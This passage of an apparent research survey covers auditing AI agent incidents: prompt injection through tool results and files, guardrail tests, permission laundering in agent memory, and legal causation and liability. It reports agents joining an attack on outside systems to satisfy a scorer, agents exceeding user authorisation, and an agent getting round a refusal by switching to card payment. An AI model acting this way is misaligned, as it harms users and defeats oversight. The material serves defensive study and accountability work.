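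The agents' behaviour somewhat supports the inferred motive. One agent that coordinated much of the work on the message board hoped to find a connection between Hugging Face's systems and its own task, and it seemed to lose interest when others found none. Participation also rose from about 20% of active agents to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way in. This suggests that the news drew others into the attack, but the news and the rise could also have had a common cause, such as new agents starting on similar tasks.

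Like Anthropic's explanation in July, the proposed explanation is that a false belief led to an attack. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. According to the investigators, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting answers they had already worked out.

An investigator with access to the model could test this explanation by re-running it from just before an agent joined the attack. In one set of re-runs, the investigator would add a message stating that the scorer checks only the final answer. In another, they would add an equally long message about something else. If far fewer agents joined after the message about the scorer, the belief about the scorer mattered. If they joined just as often, perhaps to help the others or because so many had already joined, then the reason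 that appears in 97 of the 100 transcripts would not explain the attack.

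## Accountability: whether the influence was authorised

Even when re-runs have established which inputs an action depended on, an accountability audit still has to settle whether anyone had authorised those inputs to have that effect. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, illustrate the difference with a bank transfer, and the argument runs as follows:

1. A user asks an agent to pay Alice but does not give her account number. The agent finds the number with a banking tool and makes the transfer. The number comes from the lookup, and without the lookup the agent could not have paid, so the payment depends on it.
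2. In another run, somebody has planted an instruction in the tool's result, and the agent pays Mallory. This payment depends on the lookup too.
3. Evidence of dependence therefore cannot separate the two runs. They differ because the user chose Alice. The lookup may determine which account number is Alice's, but it has no authority to choose who gets the money.
4. The auditor therefore needs a rule about what each input may determine, as well as evidence of what it did determine.

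To write such a rule exactly, divide the action into components, such as the choice of tool, the payee and the account number. Let $R_k(x)$ be the set of values that input $x$ may lead the agent to choose for component $k$. If the chosen value $v_k$ depends on $x$, the influence is authorised when

$$v_k \in R_k(x).$$

For the lookup, $R_{\text{account}}$ contains Alice's account number and $R_{\text{payee}}$ is empty.

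A list of trusted sources cannot replace this rule. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to email a summary to the user's manager. The agent takes an address from the company directory, which is a trusted source, but picks the legal team's address instead of the manager's. In 50 test cases of this kind, a check on sources alone allowed every wrong call. When the check also used a record of what the user had asked for, it blocked all 50 and allowed all 50 harmless counterparts. Ameur and colleagues supplied those records ready-made, so the test does not show how reliably software could produce them.

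### The same action with a different source

Guardrails such as CausalArmor and AttriGuard measure influence to decide which calls to allow. Ahad and colleagues tested whether such measurements indicate if an action was authorised. They built 24 cases, six each for bank transfers, emails, calendar invitations and additions to a Slack workspace. In one version of each case, the user's request supplied a value, such as Alice's account number. In another, a legitimate tool supplied the same value, while the user's permission and the resulting action stayed the same. A third version kept the tool but changed the action to one the user had not authorised, such as paying Mallory.

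They scored each version by CausalArmor's method, comparing how strongly the user's request and the untrusted tool results supported the action. A lower score means relatively more support from the tool results, which the guardrail takes as a sign of attack. Two models provided the probabilities:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Average change when the value moved from user to tool | −1.18 | −1.01 |
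| Cases in which this lowered the score | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average change when the action became unauthorised | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases in which this lowered the score | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Cases in which the harmless move had the larger effect | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

Over 96% of the harmless shift came from the value that had moved, so the score was measuring influence correctly. It also carried some information about attacks, since unauthorised actions scored lower on average. But the harmless move had the larger average effect under both models, though under Gemma its effect was larger in only a small majority of cases. A threshold that flagged no authorised actions caught 25% of the unauthorised ones under Llama and 37.5% under Gemma.

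Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard ten times on the authorised and the unauthorised action in each case. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −36.3 to +14.6 percentage points, so the data do not establish that AttriGuard blocks either kind more often. The order of its checks explains this result. AttriGuard automatically allows a call if the identical call reappears in its re-run, and sends most of the others to a judge model. The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it reviewed and 66% of the authorised ones, but 57.5% of the unauthorised calls had already passed automatically, compared with 29.2% of the authorised ones.

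AttriGuard did better in a live study where agents continued after a block. On 14 tasks containing text that conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome under study fell from 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard to 2.9% with it. The authorised outcome rose from 54.3% to 67.1%, but the interval for that change includes zero. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of 13 runs. After it blocked an authorised call, the user did not get the intended result in any of nine runs. A guardrail can therefore be useful protection even though its blocks are poor evidence for an audit. The auditor still has to find out whether each blocked call was authorised.

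Ahad and colleagues constructed the 24 cases so that one value could move between sources, so the results do not show how often guardrails make this mistake in practice. To score the unauthorised actions, they supplied each action instead of waiting for an agent to choose it. They rebuilt CausalArmor's score from its published description because the code was not available. The live study used one fixed conflicting instruction, whereas a determined attacker would change theirs in response to the defence.

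There is some evidence that the pattern occurs in ordinary work. Among 29 decisions from harmless benchmark tasks, the user's request had the most influence in 75% of those where it contained the needed value, and in 16.7% of those where the agent had to look the value up. The size of that gap is very uncertain because there were so few decisions.

### Labelling permission before measuring influence

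*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* specifies what each input is allowed to determine before measuring what it does determine. In each of its 450 tasks, a model chooses one next action given a context with eight removable pieces, such as the user's current goal, a trusted record, an old memory or a note from outside. The researchers labelled every piece separately for the tool and for each of two arguments, giving 10,800 labels in all. A piece is "valid" for one of these components if it is allowed to determine that component and supports the correct value. It is "invalid" if it is not allowed to determine the component and supports a competing value. Most other pieces are "neutral".

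In the main experiment, the researchers added one statement to the context and changed only a line identifying its source as trusted or untrusted. They tested five open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Changing the source line changed the model's choice in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the correct value, and in 1.7% when the statement supported it.

Most of these changes were improvements. For competing statements, the untrusted label turned a wrong choice into a right one in 4.0% of cases and did the reverse in 1.2%. The models therefore took account of the source, but not enough to remove the influence. Their average error rate was 6.7% without any added statement and 9.5% with a competing statement labelled as untrusted. The effect varied widely between models. The smallest made slightly fewer errors with the statement, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite made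 many more.

A further experiment looked for unauthorised influence hidden by correct actions. The researchers removed one valid piece of context, then removed all the invalid pieces as well. In 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, the model was right with the full context, wrong without the valid piece, and right again once the invalid pieces were also removed. In one task, the user had authorised two bags on a flight, while an outdated preference gave four. The model chose two bags with the full context, four without the authorisation, and two again when the outdated preference was also removed. An auditor who looked only at the original choice would be right to find nothing wrong with it in that run, but the company would still have a reason to delete the old preference.

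Stating the authorisation rule in the prompt reduced the rate of errors caused by untrusted competing statements from 14.9% to 9.5%. Mistral's error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek's did not improve. A company therefore could not defend itself merely by showing that its prompt contained the rule.

The labels were open to dispute. Three outside annotators relabelled 2,400 of them using a written guide and agreed on about two thirds before discussion. Their final consensus matched the researchers' labels 79% of the time. Some of this disagreement may be about whether a piece of context competed with the correct value rather than whether it had authority. Still, if trained people with a guide disagree this often about small artificial tasks, a company and its customer will probably disagree about a real one. The tasks deliberately mix permitted and forbidden information, so the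 error rates do not carry over to ordinary use. The source was given only as a line of text, and models may respond differently when a tool or memory system conveys it.

### Handing part of a decision to an input

Users often let something the agent will read decide part of the task. For example, a user who tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file lets the file's author choose the actions. Anyone who can edit the file can then direct the agent by adding an item, without having to trick it. The AttriGuard paper (He et al.) gives this as an example of what the system does not try to prevent.

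In the other example, a user tells the agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, and Bob otherwise. Here the page is allowed to determine the recipient, but $R_{\text{recipient}}$ contains only Alice and Bob. If text on the page leads the agent to email Carol, or to delete a message, that influence is not authorised.

A list of permitted values does not settle every such case. Suppose the page is in English but contains a planted line asking the agent to write to Bob, and the agent does so. Bob is on the list, but the user meant only the page's language to determine who gets the email. If the record includes the user's condition, the auditor can check the language, work out that the email should have gone to Alice, and find the violation without re-running anything.

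The same detail matters for a group of cases that Wang, Li and Tian (2026) exclude from their evaluation in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*. A user asks an agent to invite Alice to a software project and says her details are in a certain folder. Somebody has altered the file there to include an instruction to invite a different address. The runs with the original and altered files use the same tools and take the address from the same place, so a check of tools and sources must produce the same result for both. Wang, Li and Tian argue that the agent stayed within its authority because the user chose to trust the file.

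That seems right for the to-do list but too lenient here. The user authorised the file to supply Alice's address, not to replace Alice with somebody else. If the record named Alice as the person to invite, the second run would count as a violation. To prove that, the auditor would need an independent source for her address.

A person can also be authorised to make one kind of request but not another. In a test from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), Alice lets her assistant book the meetings that Bob asks for. After five bookings, Bob asks it to forward a confidential revenue presentation to his personal email. The assistant should ask Alice, because her permission covered only scheduling.

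*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) adds a restriction on what a source may speak about. In its tests, agents choose between software packages using the publishers' descriptions, and one publisher falsely writes that a competitor's package is no longer under development. The descriptions are supposed to influence the choice, and the user authorised either package. But in the researchers' view, a publisher is entitled to describe its own product, not to declare a competitor's discontinued. The package promoted by the false claim won in all 72 test pairs, both with and without labels identifying each description as the publisher's own statement. Thirteen other agents chose that package in 50.7% of decisions, with rates from zero to nearly 100%. An auditor can check who published a description without finding out whether its claims are true.

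### What the record must contain

For the two instructions in He and colleagues' examples, a sufficient record might look like this:

| Field | Email to Alice or Bob | To-do list in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted action | One email | Any listed task, except payments |
| Input that may steer | The named web page | The file as it stood when the user gave the instruction |
| What it may determine | The recipient | The tools and their arguments |
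| Permitted values | Alice's and Bob's addresses | Any within the user's own permissions |
| Basis for the choice | The page's language | The listed tasks |
| Validity | This request only | Until the end of the day, unless the user withdraws it |

The user would have to add the exclusion of payments and the time limit. Without a saved version of the file, the auditor could not tell which tasks the user had accepted.

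The validity field matters because a log of actions does not establish that authority was valid when the agent used it (Janssen, 2026, *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*). An auditor also needs to know who granted the authority, what it covered, and whether anyone had revoked it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed identity standard, requires a field for whoever most recently delegated authority, but the field for constraints on the agent is optional. Authorisation rules also have to be specific to each tool. For example, an argument named `query` is harmless content in a search but can be a command in a call that changes a database (*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, 2026).

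The agent should not be the only one to record approvals of its actions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) examines an invented firm's claim that a person approves every external email. The firm's policy requires a prior grant, approved by a signed-in person, that names the recipient and identifies the attachment. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the complete log of the separate authorisation server contains no grant, so the email violated the policy. For another, the server's log has been lost, so the auditor cannot decide whether the email complied. The paper proves that if only the audited party records approvals, no sound procedure can confirm that every action was approved, because the records could be identical whether or not a person had approved.

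Even an honest agent can corrupt its own record of permissions. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, had models maintain a memory of changing permissions, which other models used to decide whether to act. In one example, a buyer has permission to order lunches from a supplier, and a purchasing record lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model adds refreshments to the permission in its memory, and a later order for them appears authorised.

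When models updated a structured memory step by step, such false permissions covered up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. The models that relied on the memory acted on a false permission in 99.0% of trials. The rate of unauthorised actions averaged 0.8% when a model wrote the memory in one go from the full history, compared with 27.7% when it updated the memory step by step. An auditor should therefore compare an action with the original grant, not with the agent's note of it.

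### How much anyone can write in advance

Wang, Li and Tian's system, AuthGraph, records what is authorised before the agent reads any outside data. A model given only the user's request and the list of tools plans the expected calls and lists the permitted sources for each important argument. In a travel booking, for example, the flight code may come from the flight search but not from a hotel listing. For some requests, such as replying to urgent emails, the steps cannot be planned in advance, so the model marks a point for further planning and limits which tools the later plan may use.

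On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, this reduced successful attacks from 40% to 1%, while the agent completed only slightly fewer ordinary tasks (76%, down from 79%). Without the check on the sources of arguments, 18% of attacks succeeded. So an advance record can specify where a value is allowed to come from before anyone knows the value. But the planner's record is a model's interpretation of the request, and the user may never have seen it. In AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks that Wang, Li and Tian also used, about 40% of the requests explicitly make part of the decision depend on something the agent will read.

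Many requests also omit limits that a record would need. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. If a planner fills such gaps with strict defaults, the agent becomes less useful. In one of Ameur and colleagues' tests, a strict version blocked 16 of 30 ordinary requests because it could not match the database or service address. A version that asked the user about unclear cases let 28 through, on the assumption that the user always answered correctly.

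Asking the user may also help agents stay within their authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) records what the user requested in each of 286 tasks and which actions would exceed the request. Agents exceeded it in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, at similar rates whether or not the extra action did direct harm. They did so in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% of runs in which they did not, though the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

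A practical arrangement is to set general limits and permitted sources in advance, and to have a person approve the exact payee, account and amount before a large payment. If the rule requires only this approval, the auditor can compare the payment with the approved details and does not need to know which input supplied them. The approved details may still be wrong, since the agent may have shown the approver a false account number. The company should write the rule before any harm occurs, because afterwards everyone involved has a reason to prefer one reading of the request.

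### The five cases

- COPY. If the company designated the file as the source for suppliers' account numbers, its influence was authorised even if the number was out of date. The agent complied with the rule and still paid the wrong account.
- SWITCH. Both payment methods were available to the agent, so the question is whether this page could choose between them. A company might let a supplier's own page set a deadline for its invoices but give other pages no say.
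- DUPLICATE. Suppose only one of the two files is an authorised source. If the rule requires the number to have come from that file, the log cannot settle whether the agent complied. If the rule requires only that the authorised file contain the number, it did.
- RELAY. The memory note should have no more authority than the document behind it. If the rule permits account numbers from memory without regard to their origin, saving a false number is enough to make it an authorised one.
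- REFUSAL. The refusal had the authority to stop the first payment. Whether the card charge broke a rule depends on how the company worded the limit. If it applies to any payment of an invoice, the charge was a violation. If it applies only to the first tool, the agent found a gap in the rule.

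## Blame: legal causation, foreseeability and fault

An auditor may find out what a payment depended on, and that nobody had authorised the influence, without settling who must bear the loss. Courts settle that question in negligence cases by considering whether the defendant was at fault, whether the fault was a factual cause of the harm, and whether the harm falls within the scope of the defendant's liability. Most of the rules described here are American and come from cases about physical harm. When the loss is purely financial, as in a payment to the wrong account, the parties' contracts may matter more.

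### Factual cause

The usual test of factual cause is whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's conduct. The third *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, adopts this test in its volumes on physical and emotional harm. The test is counterfactual dependence applied to a person's conduct instead of an input.

The Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) defines "conduct" as the culpable acts or omissions on which the claim is based. If an alarm clock fails to ring and its owner is therefore on the road at the time of an accident, the clock's failure is part of the chain of events but is not conduct in this sense. Similarly, an ordinary request to pay an invoice is part of the chain of events in an agent's run but is not culpable.

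This determines what the auditor should substitute for an input. Suppose in COPY an employee neglected to update the supplier's account number. A careful employee would have updated the file, so the auditor should correct the number rather than delete the file. If the fault was an omission, such as a missing check on memory notes, the auditor can add the check and re-run the agents. The re-run would show whether the check would have prevented the payment, but the court has to decide whether a careful company would have had it.

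A defendant can also use the test. In one California case, General Motors argued that a crash had been severe enough to break the driver's ankles whether or not her car was defective. The state's supreme court held that the trial court should have given the jury a specific instruction on that argument. In SWITCH, the web page's publisher could similarly argue that the agent would have sent an instant wire anyway.

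The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough alone, as in DUPLICATE, so courts make an exception. *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024), a Massachusetts jury instruction, uses the example of two fires that destroy a hunting lodge, either of which would have done so alone. Someone who negligently started one fire is not excused by the other. Under the same rule in the *Restatement*, each careless author in DUPLICATE would be a factual cause of the payment.

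California's exception covers only causes that operate independently. If the author of file 2 copied the number from file 1, the two files are not independent, and correcting file 1 at the start would have prevented both errors. An auditor should therefore trace where the number in each file came from before treating the files as independent causes.

The exception also covers groups of causes. Suppose the company tells the agent to pay if at least two of three files agree, and all three contain the false number. No single file is necessary or sufficient for the payment, but any two are enough. A California appeal court accepted in 2017 that such partial combinations count as multiple sufficient causes, which allows a court to hold a group liable when none of its members meets the test alone. Datta and colleagues, whose notaries example has the same pattern, give this legal use as a reason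 to identify joint causes.

California juries decide whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning a factor that is more than remote or trivial. Despite the name, even a very minor force counts if it actually contributed, so a document with a Shapley value of one tenth could be a legal cause. The third *Restatement* drops the phrase "substantial factor" because it had caused confusion.

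### Scope of liability

Any harm has many factual causes, so the law limits which of them lead to liability. The *Restatement* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her toe and breaks the toe. Handing over the gun was a factual cause of the injury, but it was careless because the gun might go off, not because the child might drop something heavy. That carelessness does not make the hunter liable for the broken toe.

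Hart and Honoré, in *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959, based the limits of legal causation on ordinary ideas about causes. They held that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person usually breaks the chain. If one person drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken and a breeze spreads the flames, that person caused the fire. But if the flames are dying and a second person deliberately pours petrol on them, the second person caused it. Hart and Honoré were arguing against lawyers who thought the but-for test was the only factual matter and everything else was policy. In the case law in the Judicial Council's notes, courts largely take the policy view, on the grounds that the factual causes of an event reach back "to the dawn of humanity".

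An agent's decision comes between its deployer's conduct and the harm, so a company might argue that the decision is a new act that breaks the chain of causation. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from using the defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The section took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*.

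A human attacker's act is different. Suppose that in RELAY an outsider planted the false account number, and the company that deployed the agents blames the outsider. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense*, the company would have to prove all of the following:

1. The outsider acted after the company's own careless conduct.
2. A reasonable person would consider the outsider's act a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation.
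3. The company did not know, and had no reason to expect, that the outsider would act wrongfully.
4. The harm was of a different kind from what one could reasonably have expected from the company's conduct.

The company would probably fail on the third and fourth points. Planted text is a well-known way to attack agents, and a payment to the wrong account is what a check on account numbers should prevent. Hart and Honoré's rule about deliberate acts seems to favour the company more, but Hart and Honoré also recognised that a person can be liable for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm.

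Tests of dependence can help with some of these matters and not others:

| Legal question | Evidence from tests of dependence | What the court still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct is at issue? | Value reuse and control-flow dependence identify the records involved, and so their authors | Whether the author was careless |
| Would the harm have occurred anyway? | Counterfactual dependence, with careful conduct as the replacement | What careful conduct would have been |
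| Were several causes each sufficient? | NESS, or re-runs that delete inputs in groups | Whether a contribution was too trivial to count |
| Did a later act take over? | Causal mediation estimates how much of the effect passed through it | Whether the act was extraordinary |
| Was the harm foreseeable? | None from re-running the incident | What a reasonable party would have expected |

Foreseeability depends on what people knew or should have known before the run. Earlier test results, incident reports and customer warnings are evidence of that if their dates are reliable. A re-run after the incident can show that a failure was likely, but not that anybody had reason to know this at the time, unless the company could easily have run the same test before deployment.

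### What a re-run rate could prove

In an American civil case, the claimant generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a cause of the harm. If the probability is 50% or less, the claimant loses.

A calculation from re-run rates can meet this standard. In SWITCH, the agent chose the instant wire in 90% of re-runs with the page and 30% without it, so the probability that the page was necessary is between 0.67 and 0.78. In RELAY, the same calculation gives a probability of at least 0.79 that the bad file was necessary.

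The outcome of the case could depend on the number of re-runs. With 100 re-runs of each kind in SWITCH, the lower bound stays just above one half even at the unfavourable ends of the confidence intervals, but with only ten of each it could be zero.

The main objection is that a frequency describes a class of events, while the court has to decide about one event. The standard illustration comes from a 1945 Massachusetts case. A bus forces a driver off the road at night and nobody sees whose bus it was, but one company runs 80% of the buses in town. Wells reported in *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992) that people often refused to find a company liable on such figures alone, but were much more willing to do so on the word of a witness who was right 80% of the time, even though they rated the company's involvement as equally probable in both cases.

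Philosophers have tried to explain the difference. Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that evidence against a particular defendant should have a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. A witness reports a blue bus because a blue bus was there, whereas a company's market share has no such connection to the accident. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher proposed a related condition, sensitivity, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence for a claim is sensitive if, had the claim been false, we would probably not have had the evidence. The market share is not sensitive evidence, because it would have been 80% whoever owned the bus.

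Re-run rates do better than market shares on Thomson's test, because the model and context that produced the recorded action also produce the re-runs. They do badly on sensitivity, because they do not depend on which random numbers the sampler drew in the recorded run. If the agent in SWITCH would have sent the wire on that occasion even without the page, the auditor would still have measured 90% and 30%.

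There are several replies:

- All evidence is partly statistical. Schauer defended this view in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, in 2003. We trust a witness because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right, and that too is a frequency. This weakens any sharp distinction between statistical and individual evidence, but it does not show that all frequencies are equally good evidence.
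- The class is unusually narrow. A market share covers every bus in town, and a court could have chosen another class, such as buses on that road at night. The re-runs share the recorded run's entire context, so much less is left to argue about.
- The company can change the rate. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher point out that a driver has little reason to be careful if liability depends on market share, since careful driving does not alter the share. A company can lower its agent's rate of wrong payments by adding a check, so liability based on that rate still rewards care.
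- Some logs allow a more specific test. If the company saved the random state, an auditor can re-run the agent without the page on the same random numbers. The result is sensitive evidence, although it depends on how the sampler works.

The last reply is the strongest. In the cases that the Judicial Council quotes, causation is "incapable of mathematical proof" because no one can be certain what would have happened if the defendant had acted differently. That is true of people, but much less so of a program whose complete state was saved. When the state is missing, it is best to combine the rates with evidence from the log, such as the matching account numbers in COPY.

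A threshold of one half also produces odd results over many cases. Suppose a web page raises the chance of a costly wire from 60% to 90% and never prevents one. Among 90 companies that paid by wire after their agents read the page, 30 would not otherwise have done so. But the probability that the page caused any given payment is only one third, so none of the companies can recover its loss. If the page raises the chance from 30% to 90%, all 90 can recover, although 30 would have paid by wire anyway. In a 1984 article about mass exposure to toxic products, Rosenberg proposed that defendants instead pay in proportion to the probability of causation. This approach fits re-run evidence well, but courts have adopted it only in limited areas.

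### Adding knowledge to cause

A factual cause need not be blameworthy, because the person may have had no way of knowing what would happen. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame as well as a degree of responsibility. List the situations $s$ that a party considered possible before acting, give each a probability, and let $dr(s)$ be the party's degree of responsibility if $s$ is the real situation. Then

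$$\text{degree of blame} = \sum_s \Pr(s)\, dr(s).$$

Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of whom knows who has it. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The probabilities used to calculate blame can be those that the party actually held or those that it should have held. In their example of a doctor who did not know that a drug was dangerous, the doctor's blame may be low given what the doctor believed, but high given what a competent doctor would have known.

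Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner added the cost of acting differently in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, in 2018. Suppose a party did $a$ and could have done $a'$. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which, according to the party's own beliefs, $a$ made the harm more probable than $a'$ would have, or 0 if it did not. Let $c$ be the expected cost of each action. The party's blameworthiness relative to $a'$ is

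$$\delta \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N},$$

where $N$ is a number larger than any of the costs. The overall degree is the highest value for any alternative.

Suppose a company believes that a check on memory notes would lower the yearly probability of a wrong payment from 6% to 1%, and that the check costs 2,000 euros more than doing nothing. With $N$ at 10,000, the degree is $0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.04$. If the check cost 9,000 euros more, the degree would be 0.005. The value of $N$ determines how much the cost of a precaution reduces a party's blame, and the mathematics does not determine which value to use.

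Negligence law makes a similar comparison. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947 that omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For a payment of 100,000 euros, the check would save 5,000 euros a year on average, so a company should pay 2,000 for it but not 9,000. Hand's rule determines only whether there was fault, while Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives a degree of blame. The formula doesn't establish that the omission caused a particular loss, so a court would need separate evidence of causation.

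Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, combine cause and knowledge in a scheme for agents. For each party $p$, they define a causal contribution

$$\kappa_p = h - h_{-p}.$$

Here $h$ is the probability of the harm in the run that took place, and $h_{-p}$ is its probability in an alternative run without the party's relevant decisions, or with neutral ones in their place. They then consider the party's "epistemic position", meaning the information it had or should have had, and the harms that a reasonably informed actor in its role would have foreseen. This objective standard prevents a company from escaping responsibility by skipping safety tests. Three rules turn these into shares:

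1. A party's share is proportional to its causal contribution if the harm was foreseeable to it, and zero otherwise.
2. All the shares, plus a remainder for institutions such as regulators and certifiers, add up to 1.
3. A party that contributed to a harm it could have foreseen must have a share above zero, however complex the system.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an agent that browses the web. A monitor trained on earlier runs raises one warning when the agent makes an off-target search (risk score 0.51) and another when it leaves for an outside search engine (0.43). They link the first warning to the developer of an add-on skill, who had not specified where the agent should search, and the second to the platform operator, who had not restricted navigation.

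The scores measure how well certain patterns predict failure, not how much they contribute to it. For example, an agent may turn to an outside search engine because it is already failing. Linking a warning to a particular company's omission also requires a judgement that the monitor does not provide. The example does not calculate shares, so it does not test the formula.

### Four parties in RELAY

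We can apply Hu and colleagues' rules to RELAY using the probabilities given earlier. Let $h$ be the probability of a wrong payment before either agent reads anything, which is 0.78 with the bad file. Suppose that the file's author copied the number carelessly, that the deployer did not check memory notes, and that better training by the model's developer would have cut the first agent's chance of saving the false number from 0.8 to 0.4. The user only asked the second agent to pay the invoice.

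| Party | Different conduct | Probability of a wrong payment | Causal contribution | Foreseeable? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File's author | Enters the right number | 0.16 | 0.62 | Yes | 46% |
| Deployer | Removes false notes | 0.30 | 0.48 | Yes | 36% |
| Developer | Trains the model to verify numbers | 0.54 | 0.24 | Yes, but open to dispute | 18% |
| User | Does not ask for the payment | 0 | 0.78 | No | 0% |

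The user has the largest causal contribution and no responsibility. This result is right, but it depends entirely on the judgement about foreseeability. If the company had told the user to confirm new account numbers by telephone, and the user had not done so, the auditor would need to test a run that included the call.

The other three contributions add up to 1.34, so they cannot be shares as they stand. The table divides each by the total, which leaves nothing for institutions. Hu and colleagues' rules fix the ratios between the parties' shares but define the institutional remainder as whatever is left over, so somebody has to choose its size, and it need not be zero. With a remainder of 20%, the shares would be 37%, 29% and 14%.

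The developer's share is the most open to dispute. A developer knows in general that models save unverified statements, but may know nothing about this company's payments. Measuring the agents' behaviour could not settle whether the harm was foreseeable to the developer. If a court found that it was not, the developer's share would fall to zero, and the author's and deployer's shares would rise to 56% and 44%.

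The scheme still gives a share of 46% if the author planted the number on purpose, because it ignores intention. Most people, and most courts, would blame a thief more than a careless clerk. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, people intend an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action been unable to affect it. By this definition a thief intends to divert the payment, because he would have no reason to plant a number that could not divert it.

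The scheme has a more serious flaw in DUPLICATE. If two careless authors each wrote the false number, removing either mistake alone changes nothing, so both have a causal contribution of zero. The first rule then gives them no responsibility, and the third applies only when the contribution is above zero. All the blame would pass to institutions. Courts made the exception for multiple sufficient causes to avoid this kind of result. Replacing $\kappa_p$ with a Shapley value would repair the scheme but require more re-runs.

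Legal shares also work differently from those in the table. California juries assign percentages of fault, but a claimant can often collect all of a financial loss from any one party at fault. The deployer in RELAY might therefore have to pay everything first, then recover the other parties' shares from them.

### European law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires logs but does not define causation. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically, including those that help identify when it may present a risk. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A list of tool calls with times might satisfy these articles but lack the context needed for a re-run. People can also bring claims years after the event, when a company may lawfully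 have deleted the log.

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It generally has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, and less for deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act does not define "causal link", but a serious incident is one that the system leads to "directly or indirectly", which seems to include harm that passes through a memory note or another agent. The link is between the system and the incident, so a provider may have to report before it knows which input was responsible. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which may be the Act's most useful rule for an auditor who wants to re-run the agent.

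The EU has postponed most of these duties, including those in Articles 12, 19 and 26. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the deadline for the main list of high-risk uses, such as assessing credit or job applications, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The deadline for other high-risk systems is August 2028. Article 73 is in a separate chapter, which the original Act scheduled for 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it is doubtful how much it can require before the rules for those systems apply. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the amendments as mostly cosmetic and a way of buying time. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would probably not count as high-risk even after the new dates.

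The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and the claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- Disclosure: if the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
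- Typical damage: if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- Excessive difficulty: if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it would presume is likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The directive leaves "causal link" undefined, so national courts will presumably apply their own tests. They also apply their own standards of proof. German judges, for instance, generally have to be convinced of a fact, and the 0.67 to 0.78 for the page in SWITCH might not be enough.

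None of the five payment cases would fall under the directive, because only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or the loss of data, with exclusions for professional use. The directive could cover an agent that deletes somebody's family photographs after misreading a web page. The owner could ask for the logs, and a developer that withheld them would face the presumption of a defect. But disclosure covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a developer that never recorded the context might have nothing to disclose. The owner would then have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

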